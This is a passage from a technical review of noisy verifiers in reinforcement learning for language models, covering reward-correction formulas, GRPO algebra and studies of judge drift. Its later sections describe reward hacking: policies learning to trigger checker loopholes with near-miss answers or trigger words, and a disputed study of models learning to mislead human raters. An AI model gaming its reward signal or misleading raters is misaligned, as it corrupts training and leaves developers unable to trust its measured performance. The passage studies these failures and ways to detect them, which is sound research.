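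Some published figures are easy to misread as false-negative rates. *TinyV* reports false negatives of over 38% for a rule checker, but Gupta and Joshi explain that this is the share of rejected answers that were correct. If a checker rightly accepts 800 of 1,000 answers and 38% of its 200 rejections are wrong, it has rejected 76 of the 876 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 9%.

### Correcting a single reward

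For one answer with raw reward r, which is 1 or 0, the correction is

corrected reward = (r − (1 − Sp)) / J.

The MATH-500 judge accepts 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. At these rates, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67, so the corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Its average over many answers is the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the pass rate.

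Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this formula into reinforcement learning from earlier work on noisy labels in supervised learning. They proved that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still finds the best policy when it uses corrected rewards. As with robust DPO, the correction requires more data, and their upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/J². They also suggest mixing raw and corrected rewards, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

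On five Atari games, their correction raised average scores by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were. Games differ importantly from question answering because an agent in a game can collect a reward at every step, so false positives can reward it simply for staying in play. A policy that answers questions gets one verdict per answer.

### Why the group average removes most of the correction

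The average of the corrected rewards in a group is (r̄ − (1 − Sp)) / J, where r̄ is the average raw reward. Subtracting it from a corrected reward leaves

(r − r̄) / J.

The false-positive rate no longer appears as a separate term, so the correction depends on the checker's error rates only through J. In the group where the checker accepts five of eight answers, correction with J = 0.5 doubles the advantage of accepted answers from 0.375 to 0.75 and that of rejected answers from −0.625 to −1.25. The correction would be the same whether the checker had no false positives and a 50% false-negative rate or a 50% false-positive rate and no false negatives.

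With perfect verdicts and a large group, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − π and a wrong one has −π, where π is the policy's true pass rate on the question. Class-conditional errors change the average advantages to J(1 − π) and −Jπ, so the policy still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for Dr. GRPO and show that misestimating the error rates only rescales the update further.

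A prior on a checker's overall sensitivity and specificity is therefore mostly a prior on step size. If a developer overestimates specificity by ten points, and so believes J is 0.6 when it is 0.5, her training steps will be 17% smaller than she intended. This hardly matters, because developers choose step sizes by trial and error. But if she used the same figures to score a model that is right half the time, her corrected pass rate would be about 8 points too high.

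In practice, the correction may barely change even the step size. Optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. Full GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which exactly cancels a correction applied before that division. Only the sign of J still affects training, because a negative J would reverse every update.

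The cancellation holds only if the checker has the same error rates on all answers to a question. It fails if the policy can learn to write answers that trigger the checker's mistakes.

### Where the error rates still matter

The penalty for leaving the starting model does not shrink when errors weaken the reward. Without division by the standard deviation, training that runs to its optimum satisfies

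odds of a correct answer = starting odds × exp(J/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.5. A perfect checker brings the policy to 65%, while a checker with J = 0.5 brings it to only 40%, however long training lasts. Dividing the rewards by J restores the 65%, but so does halving β. Here the prior on J acts as a prior on the strength of the penalty.

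Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets. In full GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the raw rewards. With perfect verdicts, this gap is 2.0 for a question the policy gets right half the time and 3.3 for one it gets right 10% of the time. With the MATH-500 judge, both gaps are about 1.0, because false positives make the rewards on the hard question vary almost as much as those on the easier one. The judge's errors therefore remove the extra weight on hard questions, which may not be a loss, since Dr. GRPO removes it deliberately.

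To restore the original weights, El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the variance of the true rewards by subtracting the part that labelling errors would add. With only five answers per question, the estimate can be impossible. If Llama3.1-8B-ORM accepts four of the five, the Rogan-Gladen pass rate for the group is 127% and the estimated variance is negative, so the algorithm substitutes a small positive constant.

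Error rates can also differ between questions. If J is 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.2 for proofs, Dr. GRPO learns four times as strongly from arithmetic as from proofs, and one global correction leaves that imbalance in place. A wrong answer key can make J negative for a single question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that the wrong answer is reinforced only if the policy can produce it. If the policy never does, the checker rejects the whole group and the question contributes nothing to training.

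### Training with J above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these averages imply over a whole training run. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the true pass rate changes at the rate

dπ/dt = η · (J/σ) · [π(1 − π)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the pass rate climbs towards 100% if J is positive, stays put if J is zero and falls towards 0% if J is negative. They summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": errors delay learning but don't change where it ends. At J = 0.5, they expect training to take about twice as many steps. A question that the policy never answers correctly stays at zero whatever the checker does.

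They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then flipped some at random. The table shows the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

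| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction, with a sharp break at J = 0. The results do not show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues take no position on this. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than a J so close to zero would suggest. They suggest this may be because a failing model writes answers that exceed the length limit, which get a reward of zero even if they were on the right track, pushing J down further.

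With J fixed at 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, since the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. Early training explains the result better. At a pass rate of 13%, J/σ is about 0.7 with only false positives and 1.6 with only false negatives, because rewards vary less when a checker rarely accepts an answer. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, since such a checker often rejects the whole group.

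*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more compute can make up for a noisy checker. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and increased the number of answers sampled per question. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted. This counts against the advice to use more compute, but it only partially tests the theory, because progress in the equation above depends on the number of training steps, and sampling more answers per question only reduces the random variation in that progress.

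### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues derive two corrections. The backward correction is the corrected reward described earlier. It needs both error rates and becomes noisy when J is small. The forward correction reweights the answers in the update and needs only the false-negative rate.

One error rate can be enough, as subtracting the checker's sensitivity from the raw reward shows. A correct answer then has an average weight of Se − Se = 0, and a wrong answer has (1 − Sp) − Se = −J. The policy moves away from wrong answers, which on average has the same effect as moving towards correct ones. The false-positive rate affects only how strongly the policy moves, and the method never divides by J. In the experiments, the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise.

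Their system estimates the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule checker rejects. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and the model judges six of 60 sampled rejections to be correct. This implies that about 60 of the 600 rejected answers were correct, so the false-negative rate is 60/460, or about 13%. The calculation assumes that all the answers the rule accepts are correct and, less plausibly, that the small model makes no mistakes.

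Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2 when false negatives depended on an answer's format, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real checkers' errors, the gains over the plain rule reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also harmed abilities outside the training task. Llama 3.2 3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

It would be surprising if a constant change in step size explained an 11-point gain. But errors that depend on format are not class-conditional, so the J analysis doesn't predict how large the gain should be. The corrections also come after group normalisation, so they no longer cancel.

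A second checker can also relabel answers. *TinyV* uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers and restores the rewards of those the model classifies as correct. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step.

### Testing correction with estimated rates

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from a calibration set and then held them fixed during training. For school mathematics, they set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems and corrupted half of the correct answers, for instance by changing numbers, which gave 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. The false-positive rate therefore describes artificial mistakes, which may be easier to detect than a policy's own. They trained two small models for ten epochs (passes through the data) with five answers per question and a penalty weight of 0.01. With Dr. GRPO, accuracy was:

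| Policy | Checker | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B (programming) | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B (programming) | 8.6% | 8.7% |

They also flipped true verdicts at random at known rates. Correction helped in 27 of 28 such comparisons with Dr. GRPO. That made 33 of 34 overall, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The exception was a short run with very tight limits on how far each update could change the policy.

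It is less clear whether the gains come from removing bias. For Dr. GRPO, dividing by J has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty, and the paper reports no uncorrected run with those settings changed directly. One result suggests that the original settings were too conservative for Llama-3.2-1B. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the corrected model reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on perfect verdicts reached 65.7%. If the correction only recovered the clean signal, it should not beat training on perfect verdicts by five points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

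Their tests of full GRPO give an idea of how much results vary by chance. One version corrects the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which by their own algebra leaves every advantage unchanged. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Since this version is mathematically the same as uncorrected GRPO, apart from small constants for numerical stability, the fall is more likely due to variation between runs than to harm from correcting the mean alone, which is their explanation. The version that also adjusts the variance reached 79.1% and 75.2%, gains of under three points, which are smaller than that variation.

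### Why some studies find noise harmless and others costly

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, and it reached 75.9% with clean rewards. J averages 0.2 across those questions, so the theory predicts slow learning in the right direction. When the rewards were reversed for half of the questions, J averaged zero and the model failed to learn.

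In the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi explain the difference between the two findings by the training set-up, which has a fixed number of epochs, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and no clipping (a limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability).

The penalty is probably the least important of these. Even at J = 0.1, the worst case tested, a question that starts with a 10% pass rate would settle above 99.9% with a penalty weight of 0.01. Clipping seems to matter more. In a short 50-step run with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy without correction from 51.3% to 57.0%. Adding the correction raised accuracy another four points, so clipping did not replace the correction.

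The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell by 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and by 27 points for Qwen3-4B. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. They also cite a programming experiment in which flipping whole groups of verdicts at rates up to 15% reduced scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts reduced them by 3.0 to 4.7. J is therefore a poor guide to the size of the accuracy loss under random errors, though it indicates the direction of learning well.

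*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows in theory that a wrong reward can sometimes help by keeping a policy from settling on mediocre answers. Some of the studies that report noisy data to be destructive used wrong answer keys drawn from the model's own mistakes, which are far from random.

### Improvement from random rewards

A reward that ignores the answer has J = 0, so the policy should learn nothing from it. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

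Researchers disagree about the cause. One group argues that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code, because it affects likely and unlikely answers differently. Another attributes the effect to contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark Qwen could not have seen. A third group calculates that the clipping effect is too small to provide a signal. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model.

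Whichever explanation is right, a rising benchmark score does not prove that a checker has a positive J. A developer can test this by training a second copy of the model on random rewards and comparing the two models' scores. Gupta and Joshi include this baseline in their recommended reporting standards.

### What a full prior could add

None of the methods in Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies carries a prior over both error rates through training. They use point estimates, like the Magder-Hughes algorithm. El Mansouri and colleagues mention a related 2024 approach that uses Bayesian ensembles of reward models, but it represents uncertainty about the reward, not about a checker's sensitivity and specificity.

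For global rates, a full prior would change little. Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers and rejects 70 of 100 wrong ones. With flat priors, the 95% interval for J runs from about 0.48 to 0.69, so the right multiplier for the advantages lies between 1.4 and 2.1. The multiplier's posterior mean is only about 3% higher than the value from the point estimate of J. El Mansouri and colleagues had even better data. Their formula guarantees an estimate of J for Llama3.1-8B-ORM within 23.5% of the truth, and the usual binomial calculation gives a margin of about 10%.

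A prior would matter more if the developer estimated separate rates for different kinds of question. Suppose she audits 50 correct and 50 wrong proofs, and the judge is right on 60% of each. The estimate of J is 0.2, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.39, so the multiplier could be from under 3 to over 100. Using the point estimate would multiply both the advantages for proofs and their noise by five.

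A hierarchical prior like the one for the antibody laboratories would help. If J lies between 0.5 and 0.7 for most other kinds of question, the prior would pull the estimate for proofs upwards and make the extreme multipliers implausible. El Mansouri and colleagues leave question-specific rates to future work.

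## Label errors that follow the model being trained

The corrections in the previous section treat a checker's error rates as fixed, but training changes the answers the checker grades. If the policy moves towards wrong answers that the checker accepts, specificity falls even though the checker is unchanged. A correction that uses the old rates then overestimates the pass rate, and one cannot detect the mistake from the verdicts alone.

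### A corrected pass rate of 87.5%

Suppose a policy solves half of its training questions and cannot yet solve the other half. A judge accepts 90% of correct answers. It always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of all wrong answers, and always rejects the rest. Before training, the developer audits 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and finds that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9.

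On the unsolved questions, every answer the judge accepts is wrong. Because GRPO compares answers within each question, training on these questions can only make the kind of wrong answer the judge accepts more common. If that kind grows to 70% of all wrong answers, specificity falls to 0.3, even though the judge treats each kind of answer as before.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
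| True pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Raw pass rate | 50% | 80% |
| Pass rate corrected with the original rates | 50% | 87.5% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 90% | 56% |

The raw pass rate after training is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.875, which is further from the true rate of 0.5 than the raw rate is.

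Replacing the fixed rates with priors hardly helps. Adding the calibration counts to flat priors gives Beta(901, 101) for both sensitivity and specificity. With unlimited verdicts, of which 80% are positive, the 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from about 85% to 90%. A calibration set a tenth of the size widens the interval to about 83% to 97%, which still excludes the true rate. The posterior for specificity stays close to 0.9 because an unchanged judge would also produce a raw pass rate of 80% for a policy that had really improved to 87.5%.

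A corrected rate above 100% would be a warning, but it occurs only if the judge accepts more than 90% of all answers. In this example, specificity would have to fall below 0.1 for that to happen. A flat prior on specificity would include the true value, but it would allow any true pass rate from 0% to 89%.

### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

Labels can also match a policy's mistakes from the start. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers. Earlier researchers had reported that training on such keys lowered MATH-500 scores by less than five points. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Removing them left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

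The loss of accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. With every key wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in the right format. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model.

Zhu and Kang then made half the keys wrong and tried five improved training algorithms, including the forward correction, which they gave the true noise rate. None consistently outperformed ordinary GRPO on the same data, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

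On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer, so its sensitivity is zero. If half of the policy's wrong answers match the key, specificity is 0.5 and J is −0.5. On a question with a correct key, J is 1. In its simplest form, the forward correction subtracts the overall sensitivity from the reward. If half of the questions have wrong keys and the policy does equally well on both groups, that sensitivity is 0.5. Correct answers then get a weight of +0.5 where the key is right and −0.5 where it is wrong. These weights average to zero, as designed, but training still pushes the policy away from the correct answer on every question with a wrong key. A single constant cannot fix this, because it would have to reverse the sign on those questions and preserve it on the rest.

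The training reward was also misleading. It was 149% higher on average with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns rewards for its existing mistakes and stops exploring alternatives.

Keys with random whole numbers did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising, since the policy should rarely match a random number. Full GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may be part of the reason. If one answer in a group of 16 matches the key by chance, its advantage is about 3.9, so each rare match has a strong effect.

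Human mistakes did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five large models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. The forward correction did not consistently help here either.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

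A wrong key affects one question, while a flaw in the checker can reward the same habit on every question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such flaws using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can determine the truth exactly. They built one error at a time into the checker and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the problems. The table shows their accuracy afterwards on new problems:

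| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word typical of good answers | 64.3% | 54.3% |
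| Accepts any answer with a word typical of bad answers | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts, although the OLMo model had not fully caught up by the end of training. Consistent false negatives did little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy still rose.

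Consistent false positives stopped learning early or reversed it. When the checker accepted near misses, the policy learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the false-positive rate was close to 100%. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and accuracy levelled off.

The two words had such different effects because the model used each with a different method of answering. One word usually began a sound step-by-step calculation. The other appeared when the model wrote a short program and made up its output, so rewarding that word taught the model to stop calculating.

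Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing a given feature would have if the checker made no errors. They trained a separate OLMo model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Three of the runs show how little the starting error rate reveals:

| Share of answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
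|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases in the top two rows were about equally common at the start, so J was probably similar too, but one model kept improving while the other collapsed. In the third run, the phrase was about as bad a sign as in the second, but it was rarer, and the policy learned to calculate without it. An audit before training would therefore have to find which wrong answers the checker accepts, as well as how many.

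A loophole that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When the word typical of bad answers led to a false acceptance 80% of the time, training slowed substantially but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the loophole, and training was close to normal. Egashira and colleagues do not explain this. Gupta and Joshi suggest that the conditional advantage was too low, but that quantity is defined using the true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the loophole works.

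Comparing expected rewards seems to explain it better. When the loophole works 50% of the time, honest calculation earns more reward on average once the policy gets more than half of the sums right. When it works 80% of the time, honest calculation must be more than 80% accurate to earn more, which the Qwen model can only just achieve. Its accuracy did fall and then recover in that run. When the loophole always works, honest calculation can never earn more.

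The flaws were artificial and the task was simple, but the pattern held in repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model. Two checkers with the same specificity can therefore have opposite effects on training, depending on whether their false positives are random or predictable.

### Drift in judges and human raters

Real judges miss a larger share of wrong answers when they grade stronger models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a specificity of 0.68 when it graded Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.17 when it graded the stronger Qwen3-32B. Sensitivity generally rose slightly with the strength of the answering model. When weaker models were wrong, they tended to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while stronger models tended to build a consistent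 argument on an early mistake.

With a specificity of 0.17, J cannot exceed 0.17. Suppose this judge accepts every correct answer and the stronger model is right 70% of the time. The raw pass rate is then about 95%, and correcting it with the specificity of 0.68 measured on the weaker model's answers lowers it only to 92.5%.

Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, so their results do not show what happens to one model during training. The judge and the stronger model also belong to the same family, which may have lowered specificity further for that pair, but specificity fell with nearly every judge they tested.

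Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to check each answer against a rubric, or list of requirements. The reward was the weighted share of requirements that the answer met. Every 25 steps, three frontier models graded a sample of answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the rewards.

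The researchers calculated what share of the requirements newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three frontier models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. They ran each setting only once, but larger policies showed a similar rise with the weak medical judge.

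These percentages are the share of new credits that are wrong, not false-positive rates. That share can rise even with constant error rates if the policy runs out of real improvements. But the weak judge's rewards kept rising after the frontier models' scores had levelled off. With constant error rates, the raw pass rate can rise only if the true pass rate does, so if the frontier models' grades are close to the truth, the weak judge's error rates must have changed.

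The policy's real performance also declined. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other medical model was still improving at the end of training.

Even an accurate judge can reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality. Measuring sensitivity and specificity against the rubric cannot reveal this problem.

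Drift can be faster when a model supplies its own labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the model's most common answer to each question was treated as correct. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

The best-known evidence from human raters is weaker than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters had three minutes for each question about a long story and ten for each program. On questions that both versions got wrong, the raters' false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for stories and 18.3 for programs. In one story experiment, their specificity fell from 59% to 35%. Training raised the share of answers that people approved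 but barely changed the share that were correct.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, so it could not reward correctness. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general idea that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. However, the 2024 figures are a poor basis for a prior on how quickly human raters' specificity declines in ordinary training.

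### Leaky tests whose errors did not grow

Drift does not always occur. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a flaw already present in a real dataset. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, so some wrong programs pass. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, with five runs using the original tests as the checker and five using the extra tests. Zhang specified the main analyses before collecting the data.

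Rewards from the original tests were 8.37 points higher on average. On new problems, however, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points better, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter.

Four hundred steps might have been too few for the errors to spread, so Zhang ran two other small models for 800 steps. Again, the false positives did not grow. This result is convincing for one model, but for the other, the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

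As accuracy rises, fewer programs are wrong, so a constant share of wrong programs among accepted ones implies a slightly higher false-positive rate, which means slightly lower specificity. Accuracy rose by only a few points, so any change in specificity was small.

Faulty extra tests caused part of the measured error. When Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false positives for the first model, only 48% were definitely wrong programs. The rest included correct programs that the faulty tests had rejected.

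Two features of MBPP help explain why the errors did not spread. Each problem's tests accept different wrong programs, so the model cannot earn false rewards on every problem through a single habit, as it could in the arithmetic experiments. Correct programs also earn the same reward as wrong ones that pass, so where both occur, training favours neither. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, but this share did not grow.

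Zhang concludes that training selected for mistakes the models already made and did not teach new ones. Before training, he had sampled 16 programs per problem and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which problems would produce false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A prior from an audit of the starting model would therefore have worked reasonably well here. The result may not extend to larger models, to longer training, or to judges, whose blind spots often cover many questions.

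### Recalibrating on current answers

The simplest way to detect drift is to audit answers from the current policy. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that reward hacking starts late in training and that checks during the run reveal damage that doesn't show up in final scores, which is a reason to audit more often.

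A small audit can be enough to show that the error rates have changed. In the opening example, the developer believes that 98% of accepted answers are correct after training, but the real figure is 56%. If she checks 20 accepted answers, she expects to find at most one mistake but will typically find eight or nine. If her original rates still held, she would find three or more mistakes less than 1% of the time.

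She must then decide whether to keep the old calibration counts. Suppose she checks 100 random current answers and finds that 50 are wrong, of which the judge rejected 15. Adding these counts to Beta(901, 101) gives Beta(916, 136), which still puts specificity at 0.87 and the corrected pass rate at about 87%, because the old data outweigh the new by twenty to one. If she starts from a flat prior instead, she gets Beta(16, 36), with a mean of 0.31, but the corrected pass rate could then be anywhere from near zero to about 70%. With J now around 0.2, she would do better to rely mainly on the 100 audited answers, which directly give a pass rate of 50%, plus or minus 10 points.

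A prior that allows for drift is a compromise:

logit(Spₜ) ~ Normal(logit(Spₜ₋₁), τ)

Here t is the audit number, and τ describes how far specificity usually moves from one audit to the next. Setting τ to zero pools all the audits, just as setting σ to zero pooled the antibody laboratories. A fall in specificity from 0.9 to 0.3 over ten audits requires an average step of about 0.3 on the log-odds scale, so with a much smaller τ, most of the fall would be missing from the estimates.

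Re-estimating the judge's error rates corrects the measured score, but it doesn't correct the training. With GRPO, a new overall value of J only rescales the updates, so the judge would keep rewarding the same wrong answers. The developer can use the new estimate to decide when to stop training, or to find and remove questions on which J has become negative.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no audits. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap closely followed the frontier models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, while the judge's own scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end.

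Another approach is to include the drift in the calibration data. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) considers systems that propose candidates, score them with a cheap checker and stop when one looks good enough. False acceptances can build up as the system adapts to the checker. The paper's method uses trusted labels from complete past runs. For example, to decide whether to accept a candidate in round 40, it compares the recent scores with those leading up to wrong candidates in round 40 of earlier runs, when those systems had adapted for just as long. The method can then keep the expected share of accepted candidates that are wrong below a chosen limit.

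That guarantee requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the old ones. This assumption may be reasonable for repeated searches with one system, such as the protein-design runs in their experiments. It is harder to justify when training a new model, because developers rarely have many labelled runs of the same kind.

### Better labels and periodic trusted checks

Relabelling works best when the errors are in an answer key, because developers can correct the key before training. The BIRD results show that this can add up to 12 points, but replacing MBPP's original tests with the far larger set hardly improved the trained model, even though it removed the inflated rewards. A judge's errors are harder to correct in advance because they concern answers that the policy has not yet written.

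Developers can retrain a judge on its past mistakes, but the policy may find others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which retraining cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen before. A new search still found a kind of wrong answer that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

*Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random selection of the rubric's requirements at each training step to make false rewards less predictable. A habit that satisfies only some of the requirements is then not always rewarded. This fits the finding that policies did not exploit a loophole that worked only some of the time, but random omission also makes rewards for good answers noisier.

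Egashira and colleagues tested occasionally using a perfect checker. Using it on one step in ten restarted learning in the runs that had levelled off. In the worst case, that rate only slowed the collapse, and the policy needed the perfect checker on every second step.

In most of these runs, the policy kept triggering the error but also learned to calculate correctly in the same answer, so the flawed checker accepted everything and its specificity fell to nearly zero. Because the checker then gave every answer the same reward, the policy learned only from the trusted steps. A policy can therefore keep improving after specificity collapses, but the flawed checker's verdicts can no longer be used to measure the improvement.

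The perfect checker in these experiments was a program that cost almost nothing to run. Each step used 256 answers, so checking one step in ten over 500 steps requires 12,800 trusted labels. Having people supply them would cost far more than the audits of a few hundred answers that most corrections assume.
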